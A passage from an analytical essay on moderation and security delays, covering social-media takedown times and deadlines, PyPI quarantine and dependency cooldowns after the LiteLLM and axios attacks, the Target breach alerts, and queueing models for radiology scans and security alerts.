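| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 80% | 38% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 92% | 71% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 95% | 80% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 98% | 90% |

The last two columns are calculated from the formula and are only approximate. The real data contain more very old posts than the curve predicts, so Truong and colleagues consider their averages optimistic.

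The ranking is also a poor guide to how quickly each platform deals with dangerous posts. About 92% of YouTube's decisions concerned copyright, with an average delay of 276 days. For hate speech, the average delay was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. The gap was still wide for some serious material, such as child endangerment, where YouTube averaged 88 days and TikTok averaged one.

Platforms report these data themselves. They attribute more than 99% of their moderation decisions to their own terms and conditions, which spares them a legal assessment, so Truong and colleagues' figures describe only the small remainder, which may be unusual. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) examined 353 million records from the database's first 100 days and found many inconsistencies, with the most in records from X, formerly Twitter. A later audit, *When Transparency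 Falls Short* (2026), found that X's records showed a delay of exactly zero, which is hard to believe of any platform, but Truong and colleagues left X out of their analysis.

The database also does not cover posts that platforms never removed. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) searched Twitter for severe hate speech by keyword and found explicit violations that were still public. Removed posts are also hard for outsiders to check. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that they disappear from the tools that platforms offer to researchers, even if they had already reached large audiences.

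### A simulation of faster removal

Leaving illegal posts online to see how far they spread would be unethical, so Truong and colleagues simulated the spread. Their model contains 10,006 accounts connected by about 1.8 million follower links, taken from real Twitter data. At each step, accounts post new messages or reshare ones from their feeds, favoring appealing, recent and popular messages. A small share of messages are illegal, and at each step the model deletes some of these from every feed, at a rate that matches the survival curve for a chosen τ.

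Truong and colleagues ran the model 70 times without removals and 70 times for each removal delay. When removal took less than nine hours on average, illegal content fell by about 95% or more on every measure. When it took one day on average, views of illegal content and the number of accounts that saw any both fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal barely changed the amount of illegal content in people's feeds. On these results, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube remove illegal posts too late to affect their spread.

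The general shape is plausible, and it hardly changed when Truong and colleagues varied the share of illegal content or replaced the Twitter network with an artificial one. The figures for delays shorter than a day need more caution. The model appears to advance one day at a time, since it uses daily activity levels. At each step it removes a share 1 − exp(−1/τ) of illegal posts, with τ in days. That share is 93% for an average delay of nine hours and 63% for one day, close to the reported reductions. If the steps are a day long, the nine-hour threshold mostly reflects their length, and the model can't show how posts spread from hour to hour.

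It also leaves out recommendations from accounts that a user does not follow, which matter a lot on TikTok. It assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as others, although a pirated film and a fraudulent advertisement probably spread very differently. It also assumes that one removal deletes a message everywhere, but Facebook had to find 300,000 copies of the Christchurch video separately.

### How much of the audience had already seen a post

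Real Facebook data give a better idea of the first few hours. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) followed 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian during the summer of 2023. They trained a model to predict how much engagement (likes, shares and comments) each post would eventually receive. For each post that disappeared, they compared the predicted engagement with what the post had received by then.

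Removal prevented only 24% to 30% of the predicted engagement because most engagement comes early. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research*, a typical post took three hours to get half of its engagement, and 83.5% came within 48 hours. Goldstein and colleagues had also found that posts were usually removed after they had received most of their engagement.

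Most of the removed posts in Edelson and colleagues' study were spam, so the result may not hold for violent or illegal material. The researchers checked English-language pages only once every six hours, so they could have missed posts that Facebook removed between checks. They also could not observe anything Facebook blocked at upload. Both gaps would make moderation look slower than it was.

These data suggest that the simulation's 60% is too high for Facebook. If removals followed the survival curve with an average delay of one day, only about 12% of offending posts would be gone within three hours, when a typical post has half of its engagement. Even if the rest of the engagement came as late as the 48-hour figure allows, removal could prevent at most about 51% of the total.

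Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, were more hopeful about a 24-hour deadline. They modelled harmful posts as a contagion: each post prompts an average of *n* more, and those prompt others in turn. If *n* is below 1, the chain dies out, and the expected number of posts in it, including the first, is 1/(1 − n). Removing every post 24 hours after it appears lowers *n*, because a removed post can't prompt any more.

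They estimated *n* from Twitter discussions in 2022. For posts with the hashtag #climatescam, it was typically about 0.75, which gives an expected chain of four posts. Half of the direct responses came within about seven and a half minutes, but by their fitted curve around 14% came after more than a day. Removing a post after 24 hours would prevent those late responses, which would lower *n* to about 0.65 and shorten the expected chain to about 2.8 posts, a reduction of 29%. For #americafirst, with an *n* of 0.44, the reduction would be 13%.

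So a late removal can achieve more than a post's own engagement suggests, because each response it prevents would have prompted others. But Schneider and Rizoiu assume that the platform finds every harmful post in the chain and removes each within 24 hours, which no platform comes close to. They also count new posts, not the people who saw them. Edelson and colleagues' measure is more relevant for a video like that of the Christchurch attack, where each view may do harm.

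### Deadlines in law

The DSA requires platforms to act "expeditiously" against illegal content but sets no fixed deadline, although Schneider and Rizoiu treated the deadline as 24 hours. Germany's earlier law, NetzDG, required platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours and other illegal posts within seven days. The strictest deadlines now apply to particular kinds of material or to government orders.

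| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Illegal content in general | No fixed time | The platform learns of the content |
| EU terrorist content regulation | Terrorist content | 1 hour | An authority's removal order arrives |
| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images shared without consent | 48 hours | A valid removal request arrives |
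| India's IT Rules | Content that authorities consider unlawful | 3 hours | An official demand arrives |

The EU's one-hour rule has applied since June 2022. A national authority judges the material before ordering its removal, so the platform mainly has to carry out the order. The platform must keep removed material for six months, so it can restore a post after a successful challenge.

Under the Take It Down Act, the platform must judge whether a request is valid and also remove duplicates of the image. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing these duties on 19 May 2026. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC asks people to report any platform that has not acted after 48 hours.

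In February 2026, India cut its time limit for removing posts from 36 hours to three, Hairsine (2026) reported in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its legal immunity for what users post. In March, the government was considering a limit of one hour, according to exchange4media's *Govt may shorten online content blocking window to one hour* (2026).

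These deadlines all start when the platform is notified of a post or otherwise learns of it, but most of the delay seems to come earlier. Truong and colleagues point out that platforms already report a median of less than 24 hours between notification and action, even though the average illegal post on Facebook stays up for a month. If Facebook takes one of those 31 days to act on a notice, a one-hour deadline would shorten the total by about 3%. This estimate is rough because it combines a median for all kinds of notices with an average for illegal posts. The delay formula in the first section measures delay from publication, and a deadline shortens only the last part of it.

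Deadlines help most when somebody spots the post quickly and the platform is slow to respond. A person who finds an intimate photo of themselves an hour after it appears gains a lot from a 48-hour limit. A deadline would not have helped with the Christchurch broadcast, because nobody reported it while it was live and Facebook acted within minutes once the police called.

### Removing first and reviewing later

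Critics of short deadlines mainly object that they encourage platforms to remove whatever anyone complains about. A careful decision can require knowing national law, the context of the post and sometimes the facts behind it. In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down the Loi Avia, a law with a 24-hour deadline, partly because platforms would have had no time to wait for a judge to rule.

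The penalties in the Take It Down Act favor removal. Reed Smith, a law firm, advises that the FTC can establish a breach from a single complaint, as long as it shows that someone made a valid request and the image is still up. The Act also shields platforms from liability if they remove lawful material in good faith. If keeping a lawful post were worth $1 to a platform and the FTC heard of every breach, the platform would do best to remove any post with more than about a 1 in 53,000 chance of being covered by the Act. Real platforms also care about their users' trust and won't follow this calculation exactly, but they still have a much stronger incentive to remove posts than to keep them.

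Evidence that deadlines have this effect is limited. Truong and colleagues cite a study of comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of these comments were legal, with the highest figure on Facebook in Germany, where NetzDG still applied. However, many legal comments break a platform's own rules, and the count includes comments that their authors deleted. The comparison with Sweden, which had no similar deadline, is mixed. On Facebook, 0.6% of comments disappeared in Germany and 0.5% in Sweden, while on YouTube the figures were 11.5% and 4.1%.

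Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months, according to *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026). Akash Karmakar, a technology lawyer quoted by Digital Rights Monitor, called a three-hour limit practically impossible to meet and said it left no room for judgment.

The deadline alone can't explain a 130-fold increase. The same amendments required large platforms to find and block exact copies of anything they had already removed on official orders, and Meta attributes the rise to this copy-matching. The number of orders supports that explanation, since Indian agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July, far fewer than the items Meta restricted.

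Facebook used the same matching technique against copies of the Christchurch video, which nearly everyone agreed should come down. In India, many officials, including police officers, can each order a removal, and when an order is mistaken, matching repeats the mistake wherever a copy appears. The software only checks whether two files are the same, so it can't catch a wrong order as a second reviewer might.

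Meta also appears to have blocked posts that were not ordinary copies of banned posts. A court petition by Manu Jain of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, lists birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes that Meta made unavailable in India between September and November. According to the petition, they all included the name or photograph of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. The software may have matched a photograph from a banned post and ignored the new text around it. Meta opposed the petition, and the Delhi High Court adjourned the case until 18 January. The court is also considering a challenge from the legal news site LiveLaw (2026), which lost two videos about Supreme Court proceedings.

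Errors last longer when authors don't know why a post was removed, or that a government order was involved. India's rules did not require anyone to tell them. In October 2026, a high court held that notifying affected users is essential to natural justice, according to *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) in Hindustan Times. The government then advised platforms to share takedown notices with those users, according to *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) in the same newspaper. Authors need this information to appeal, and appeals are the only step designed to catch wrongful removals.

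### False reports

A platform that removes first and reviews later gives anyone who can file a report some power over other people's posts. In 2019, YouTube sued a man in Nebraska, alleging that he had filed false copyright claims against the makers of Minecraft videos and demanded money to withdraw them. YouTube closes accounts that receive three copyright strikes, so a few false claims could threaten someone's livelihood. The man later apologised and agreed to pay $25,000.

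Groups can do the same thing by reporting a post together. A platform can reasonably treat a hundred reports as stronger evidence than one only if they are independent judgments, which reports organised in a chat group are not. A safer design uses the number of reports to decide how soon a person reviews the post, and leaves the decision to that person. Short deadlines make this harder, because a flood of reports can use up the time available for review.

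Some rules try to deter abusive reporting. The DSA requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. The Take It Down Act requires a signed request and a statement of good faith. Neither helps much against someone who uses a new account or a false name for each report. Copy-matching makes false reports more harmful, since one successful report can block every copy of a lawful image.

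### Reducing visibility while a person decides

Truong and colleagues accept much of the case against hasty removal and recommend immediate removal only for obvious cases. For the rest, a platform could limit how widely a post circulates until someone has reviewed it, for example by showing it lower in people's feeds. This reduces the damage a harmful post does during the review while keeping lawful posts online.

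Reducing a post's visibility during review works better with longer deadlines. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform could hide a reported image at once and use the 48 hours the law allows to judge the request. A three-hour deadline leaves little time for a second look, and a one-hour deadline leaves almost none. Reduced visibility also can't replace removal once a deadline arrives.

A typical Facebook post gets 83.5% of its engagement in the first 48 hours, so hiding a new, lawful post for two days could deprive it of nearly as much of its audience as removing it would. Once a reviewer clears the post, the platform could make up for this by promoting it as if it were new. That would work for a recipe, but less well for something time-sensitive, such as a report on the next day's election.

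Temporary restrictions can also last a long time. The social network Bluesky attaches labels such as "spam" or "graphic media" to posts, which can warn users or hide the post. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 206,724 labels that Bluesky later withdrew. The median time between a post's publication and the label's withdrawal was 21 hours for self-harm labels, 3.4 days for sexual content, and more than six weeks for spam. Some labels were in place for less time than this because they were added well after publication. But a post wrongly marked as spam soon after publication would have lost nearly all of its audience before the correction.

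Reduced visibility therefore works best with a quick human review, which is only possible if reviewers don't have to look at everything. They may not need to, because a small share of posts gets most of the engagement. In Edelson and colleagues' data, the top 1% of English-language posts, roughly 400 a day, received 58% of all engagement. Schneider and Rizoiu cite an estimate that one moderator handles 600 to 800 cases daily, so a single reviewer could in principle check the posts behind more than half of the engagement on these pages.

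Predicting which posts will spread widely is difficult. Half of the engagement arrives in about three hours, so the platform would have to make the prediction within minutes. A review queue ordered by predicted reach would also do little for someone whose intimate photo circulates among a few dozen classmates. In such cases, the platform still has to rely on the person harmed to report the post, and it has to respond quickly.

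## Software packages held back for a few days

Some programming tools now block new code until other people have had a few days to examine it. Delaying every post by a week would make a social network useless, but most software updates are still worth having a week late.

### Publishing first

Programmers build much of their software from ready-made components called *packages*, which they download from a public *registry*. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, and the one for Python is PyPI, the Python Package Index. Packages depend on other packages, so installing one can bring in hundreds that the programmer never looks at.

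On these registries, a new version becomes available worldwide within seconds of its author uploading it. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) contrasts this with Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, where publishing a program and distributing it are separate steps. Even a maintainer's upload goes first to an "unstable" edition and moves to the next edition after two to ten days.

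PyPI would struggle to review uploads before publishing them. It received 3.9 million new files in 2025 and has one full-time safety employee, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *PyPI exabyte year one person safety team*. At one minute per file, checking them all would take about 36 people working full-time for a year.

The registries therefore rely on audits after release. Security companies run automated scanners over new releases, outside researchers and users report what they find, and registry staff decide what to remove. PyPI (2025) processed more than 2,000 malware reports that year, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. As with legal deadlines for removing posts, these times leave out the period before anyone noticed the problem.

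### Quarantine

Until 2024, PyPI's administrators dealt with malicious projects mainly by deleting them. Deletion is very hard to undo, so a mistake could do lasting damage to an innocent author. But people could keep installing the package while an administrator checked whether it was malicious.

PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes the alternative, which is to hide a project from installation software and stop its owner from changing it until an administrator restores or deletes it. Because quarantine is reversible, administrators can use it on weaker evidence. In practice, they seem to have been nearly certain before they acted. They quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and restored only one, whose owner had broken a rule against disguised code and then fixed the violation. With so few false alarms, they could probably have acted sooner.

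Quarantine covers the whole project, including older versions that are safe. This hardly matters for a package created to spread malware, but when an attacker hijacks a popular package, its existing users lose access to the safe versions too.

PyPI also wanted projects to go into quarantine automatically at night and at weekends. One rule it considered required reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one other user. All reports from ordinary users would together count as one, so a group could not take down a rival's package by reporting it together. A version of automatic quarantine was working by March 2026.

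### The LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM is a Python package that connects programs to AI models, and users install it 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026, attackers with stolen publishing credentials uploaded versions containing malware that collected passwords and keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the timeline.

| Event | Time since upload |
|---|---|
| First report to PyPI | 1 hour 19 minutes |
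| Quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes |

People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times before the quarantine, according to PyPI. FutureSearch, the company that discovered the attack, had earlier counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, but PyPI's figure is later and comes from the registry itself. The number of victims is smaller, since one automated system can download a package many times.

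That is about 780 downloads a minute. If the rate was steady, roughly 56,000 of them happened after the first report, while PyPI was still responding. Few of these users deliberately chose the new version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetch the latest version, and FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM would have allowed the malicious versions to be installed.

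The same campaign hit another package, Telnyx, and this time the quarantine was automatic. It came 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, compared with 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM. PyPI does not explain why it took longer, but a system that needs several trusted reports cannot act until enough of them have arrived.

### How a waiting period works

A *waiting period*, also called a dependency cooldown, is a user-side setting that makes the installation software ignore any version published less than a set number of days ago and pick the newest one that is old enough. With a seven-day wait, someone who installed LiteLLM during the attack would have received an earlier, safe version. PyPI would have removed the malicious version before it was a week old.

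The registry reviews packages no faster than before, but for users who wait, the review now happens before they install a package. In the delay model from the first section, F(L) stays at zero for these users as long as the registry removes the package before the wait ends.

However, nobody has to approve the release. It goes ahead when the time is up unless someone has vetoed it, so a malicious version gets through if every scanner, researcher and administrator overlooks it.

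Nearly all packages held back by a waiting period are harmless. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes a company-wide waiting period that blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. All the ones Jurković examined were normal releases. These false alarms usually cause little disruption, because the programmer can keep using the previous version.

### How many attacks a wait would have avoided

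William Woodruff gave the idea its current name in November 2025, in a post that Willison (2025) summarised. Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. A seven-day wait would have avoided those eight, and a 14-day wait would have avoided nine.

*Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, by daniakash, has a later and larger list, covering 21 well-known incidents from 2018 to 2026. It estimates that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11, reduced the harm from two and made no difference to eight. Five of those eight were not malicious releases on a public registry, including the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers tampered with a company's own build process. Excluding those five, the wait would have blocked 11 of 16.

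That count is slightly too high. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) explains that in the March 2026 attack on Trivy, a security scanner, the attackers redirected existing version labels to malicious code. A user who asked for an old, trusted version got the new code, so waiting alone would not have helped. *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) criticises the same weakness in the software involved in the tj-actions attack, another of the 11. Leaving out both cases lowers the count to nine of 16.

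Most of the benefit of waiting comes early. Five of those nine attacks lasted about five hours or less, so a one-day wait would have stopped them, and a three-day wait would have stopped at least seven.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* also cites a review of 21 incidents in support of a three-day wait, but this appears to be the same list, so it adds no independent evidence. More fundamentally, both lists include only attacks that somebody discovered. They leave out attacks that nobody has noticed yet, which none of the waits would have stopped. The listed attackers also had little reason to plan around a wait, because few of their targets used one.

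### Which tools offer a wait

Package managers, the programs that install packages, adopted waiting periods quickly. Nesbitt counts five JavaScript package managers that added one within six months.

| Tool | Waiting period |
|---|---|
| pnpm (JavaScript) | One day by default since version 11 |
| npm, Yarn, Bun (JavaScript) | Optional |
| pip, uv, Poetry (Python) | Optional |
| Bundler (Ruby), Hex (Elixir) | Optional |
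| Dependabot (many languages) | Three days by default since July 2026 |
| Snyk's automatic upgrades | 21 days, which users cannot change |

Kochan, pnpm's lead maintainer, announced its default wait in *pnpm 11.0*. Gooding (2026) reports in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* that Cargo, Rust's package manager, was due to add an optional wait in Rust 1.100. Nesbitt found only proposals for Go, and no discussion of a wait for the Java tools Maven and Gradle.

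Dependabot is GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's packages. Its waiting period applies only to those proposals, so a programmer who installs a package by hand can still get a version published ten minutes earlier.

The defaults matter because few people choose a wait for themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot while the wait was still optional. Only 135, about 9%, adopted it in the first ten months, many of them after an automated security check warned that it was missing. Among configurations with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days, more than twice the default that GitHub later chose. The study did not measure whether the wait prevented any attacks.

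### If everyone waits

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait to install a new version depend on others being harmed first. Users who have not set a wait install it, some of them are harmed, and the resulting alarm protects everyone else. If everyone waited, nobody would raise the alarm.

The LiteLLM attack supports this objection. FutureSearch (2026) discovered the malware after another tool had installed it as a dependency. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* explains that the malware was noticed only because a bug in it crashed the machine. According to Willison (2026), Callum McMahon, who reported the malware, then used Anthropic's Claude to confirm the finding and work out whom to tell.

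Woodruff answers that security companies can examine a release without any user installing it. A second attack, a week after the one on LiteLLM, shows that this can work. Attackers hijacked the account of a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package with about 100 million downloads a week, and published versions that pulled in a separate malicious package. According to TrendAI's *Axios npm package compromised*, automated scanners flagged the separate package six minutes after its upload, 16 minutes before the first poisoned version of axios appeared. But npm didn't remove the poisoned versions until about three hours later.

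An AI reviewer also caught the attack. *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (Desimone, 2026) describes a tool that Desimone, who works at the security company Elastic, had built in an afternoon. It watches the 15,000 most popular packages on each registry, downloads the old and new versions of each release without running them, and asks an AI model whether the changes look malicious. When the alert arrived, Desimone assumed it was a false alarm and rechecked it several times. An email to npm's security address then bounced, and npm's reporting page returned an error.

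The tool had raised no false alarms, but it had been running for only a few days, and Desimone had told the model to report only what it was highly confident about, which probably makes it miss more. Users had also installed the poisoned axios by then, and Elastic's security software had separately raised alerts on one affected machine.

In the axios case, people took hours to act on malware that had been found within minutes. A waiting period suits this problem because it gives people time to believe an alert and reach someone who can remove the package.

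Suppose scanners can find seven attacks in ten without any user installing the package. If everyone waits a week, those seven harm almost nobody. The other three reach users a week later, and users discover them then. Users would be no worse off against these three than if nobody waited, although people who wait today would lose the warning they now get from those who don't. Differences in how long tools wait would also help, since people with a one-day wait would encounter the malware before people with a seven-day wait.

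Paterson's complaint about fairness is harder to answer when only some people wait, because those who don't may never have heard of the setting. Paterson suggests a queue at the registry, which would delay every new release for everyone. The small Ruby package server gem.coop offers something similar on a test site, where users can choose an address that delays new packages by 48 hours.

### Urgent fixes

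Some new versions fix security flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and waiting a week to install them leaves users exposed. Most tools therefore exempt security fixes from the wait. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, as GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains. In pnpm, the command that fixes known flaws exempts the corrected versions.

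The exception then becomes the quickest way to bypass the wait. insanitybit describes how an attacker who has hijacked a package might publish a malicious version and then obtain an official security notice for the previous one. Tools that exempt security updates from the wait would deliver the malicious version to users immediately as a fix.

Someone therefore needs to check both that the flaw is real and that the new version does little except repair it. Comparing the old and new code, as Desimone's tool does, works well here because a genuine security fix is often small. Checking only the urgent releases would also be much less work than examining every release, since few are urgent.

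Cargo's design requires programmers to name the exact version they want to install early. This prevents a false notice from triggering an automatic update, but if a programmer believes the notice, they will still install the malicious version.

An exception also doesn't help when a security fix isn't labelled as one. A programmer may not know that an update closes a security hole, and the software will hold it back like any other. PyPI recommends combining a wait with regular scans for known flaws.

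### The attacker who waits longer

A waiting period stops an attack only if someone discovers it before the wait ends, and the attacker has some control over how long that takes. Malware can crash a machine or trigger an alert within minutes if it acts on installation, but if it stays dormant for eight days, users who wait seven days get no such warning before they install it. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) predicts that patient attackers will delay their malware in this way as waiting periods become common.

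Attackers already plan around checks on age. The axios attackers first published a harmless version of their separate package, then waited 18 hours to upload the malicious one, so that the package would not look brand new. This would not have defeated a waiting period, which counts the age of each version separately. Another possible trick was to add a malicious file to an old release that users already trusted. PyPI knew of no attack that had used it, but in July 2026 it began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reported.

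insanitybit argues that waits do little to make an attacker's life harder. That seems too strong, because dormancy has costs for the attacker. The package's real maintainers have longer to notice a release they did not make, and scanners that read code can find malware that has not yet run. An attacker who wants to use stolen passwords before their owners change them also loses valuable time.

These obstacles are much smaller for an attacker who has become a trusted maintainer. The attacker behind the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a file-compression tool used across Linux systems, spent about two years earning that position. Nobody was going to report an unexpected release, because the attacker was entitled to make releases. The backdoor went undetected for five weeks, longer than even Snyk's 21-day wait, until someone noticed a system running more slowly than it should.

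## Alerts waiting for a person: the Target breach and urgent scans

The XZ Utils backdoor remained in place for five weeks because nobody knew there was anything to investigate. When attackers broke into the US retailer Target in 2013, security software raised alerts before any card data left the company, but nobody acted on them. This was asynchronous escalation, because the malware kept running while the alerts waited for a person. Urgent medical scans can also wait too long in a radiologist's queue, and AI agents can do a lot of damage while waiting for a person to answer a question.

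### The alerts at Target

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and the work of outside security experts. The attackers entered Target's network with login details they had apparently stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They installed malware on the tills to copy card details as customers paid, and different malware on an internal server to send the stolen data out.

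| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network |
| About 28 November | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious activity on a server |
| 30 November | Attackers install malware for sending data out, and the FireEye detection system raises urgent alerts about the same server |
| 2 December | Data starts to leave, and updates to the malware trigger more alerts |
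| 12 December | The US Department of Justice tells Target about the breach |
| 15 December | Target removes most of the malware |

Target's security team received the alerts but did not respond to them. The team had also not allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically. Target's officials testified that they learned of the breach only when the Department of Justice contacted them, 12 days after the first FireEye alerts. The attackers took details of about 40 million payment cards, along with personal information such as names and phone numbers for up to 70 million customers.

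The team had at least a day between the first FireEye alerts and the first transfer of data. A response in that time could have kept all the card data inside the company. After that, if the data left at a steady rate until 15 December, each day of delay exposed about three million more cards.

It remains unclear why the team did not respond. FireEye gave the malware the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate report suggests that staff may have taken the alert for a false alarm if the system raised many false alarms. *Target Missed Chances to Prevent Massive Data Breach* (Advisen, 2014) reports that John Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, told the committee that the company was asking whether different judgments might have led to different outcomes. The team had to judge the alerts without knowing, as readers of the timeline now do, which ones mattered.

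### What automatic deletion might have changed

If FireEye had deleted the malware on 30 November, it would have removed the attackers' means of sending data out before they had used it. But they would still have had access to the network, and the malware on the tills would have kept collecting card details. They updated their software twice within three days, so they would probably have tried again, perhaps with a version that FireEye did not recognise. Deletion would have given Target more time, but somebody would still have had to investigate.

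Security teams are wary of automatic blocking because it makes false alarms more harmful. An analyst can dismiss a false alert in a few minutes, but a tool that deletes files by mistake can stop a program the business needs. The malware at Target was disguised as a BMC Software product, and a tool that deletes imitations may sometimes delete the original. The first FireEye alerts came on the Saturday after Thanksgiving, when a fault in the payment system would have been very costly for a retailer.

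Some automatic responses are easier to reverse. Software can isolate a suspicious file instead of deleting it, much as PyPI quarantines a package, or cut one server's connection to the internet until a person has reviewed the alert. A company can also set limits in advance, such as the list of approved destinations for outgoing files that the Senate report suggests. Target's data went to a server in Russia, which is unlikely to have been on such a list, and the rule would have worked even if no software had recognised the malware.

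### More alerts than people can check

Many companies have a security operations centre, a team that monitors their systems and investigates alerts. Estimates of its workload vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day, though some report more than 10,000. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) uses the example of a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day, and calculates that spending ten minutes on each would require nearly 94 analysts.

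At 100 alerts a day, two analysts could do the same. But ten minutes per alert may be too short. In a survey for Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a thorough investigation took 75 minutes on average. At that rate, even 100 alerts a day would take about 16 analysts.

Many alerts therefore go unexamined. The share is 28% in Prophet Security's survey, nearly half in the SANS paper, and more than half in a survey reported in TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). Companies with products to sell wrote or paid for all three publications, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that 60% of the 250 people in Prophet Security's survey said an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident.

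False alarms cause much of the overload. Lemon (2025), in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, found that they were still the largest operational burden on security teams. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At ten minutes per alert, analysts there would spend nearly 1,700 hours reviewing alerts for each one linked to an attack. The low-prevalence effect suggests that they would also become worse at recognising those alerts.

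Most teams respond by sorting alerts by severity and reviewing the most severe first. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) describes an analysis of 25 million alerts in which nearly 1% of confirmed incidents had begun as low-severity or informational alerts. If the analysis found most of the real incidents, severity is a good guide for finding them. But an attacker who learns which activity gets a low rating can stick to it, which would increase that share.

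Attackers can also hide in ordinary traffic. The malware at Target sent data out only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably because the network was busiest then.

In Prophet Security's survey, an alert waited 55 minutes on average before an analyst picked it up, and the investigation was finished more than two hours after the alert. That would have been fast enough at Target, where the main problem was that nobody acted on the alerts. In other cases the wait itself causes harm, and small changes in workload can have a surprisingly large effect on how long it lasts.

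### How sorting changes the wait

This is easy to see in radiology because hospitals record when each scan arrives and when someone reads it. Some hospitals use AI to look for urgent conditions, such as bleeding in the brain, and move suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. Unlike the AI that clears breast scans on its own, this AI only changes the order, and a radiologist still reads every scan.

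Suppose that scans arrive at random, 8 an hour on average, and that one radiologist can read 10 an hour, with some scans taking much longer than others. The radiologist has time to spare, but a queue still forms whenever several scans arrive together or one takes unusually long. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait before reading starts is

load / (reading rate − arrival rate)

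The load, or the share of time the radiologist is busy, is 8/10. The average wait is therefore 0.8/(10 − 8) = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes.

Now suppose that AI flags 10% of scans, that these take no longer to read than the others, and that the radiologist finishes the current scan before turning to a flagged one. When a flagged scan arrives, there is an 80% chance that the radiologist is busy with a scan that needs another 6 minutes on average, so the average wait for the current scan is 4.8 minutes. Flagged scans take up 8% of the radiologist's time, and dividing by 0.92 to allow for any already waiting brings the average wait to about 5 minutes. An unflagged scan has to wait for other unflagged scans too. Dividing again by 0.2, the share of time the radiologist is free, gives an average wait of about 26 minutes.

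| Scans arriving per hour | Wait without sorting | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 minutes | 5 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 9.5 | 114 minutes | 6 minutes | 126 minutes |

Sorting does not create extra reading time, so the average wait across all scans is the same as before. Flagged scans wait less and the others wait longer, including any urgent scans that the AI misses. In the busier department, a missed urgent scan waits 12 minutes longer than it would have without AI.

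Urgent patients as a group still benefit if the AI does better than chance. In the busier department, an AI that flags 90% of urgent scans cuts their average wait from 114 minutes to about 18. The average would stay at 114 minutes only if the AI flagged 10% of urgent scans, the same share as flagging at random.

Most of the difference between the two departments comes from being close to full capacity. A 19% rise in arrivals makes the unsorted wait almost five times as long. An attacker can exploit this in a security team's queue. If a team can handle 10 alerts an hour and receives 8, an attacker who triggers another 1.5 false alarms an hour raises the average wait from 24 minutes to nearly two hours. With two or more extra false alarms an hour, the queue keeps growing. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) similarly argues that security teams' most serious failures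 come from sudden surges in alerts, not from the usual volume.

Sorting alerts by severity protects a team from this flood only if the false alarms look minor. If an attacker can make them look severe, the team investigates them first while the alert about the real attack waits.

### The FDA's queueing model

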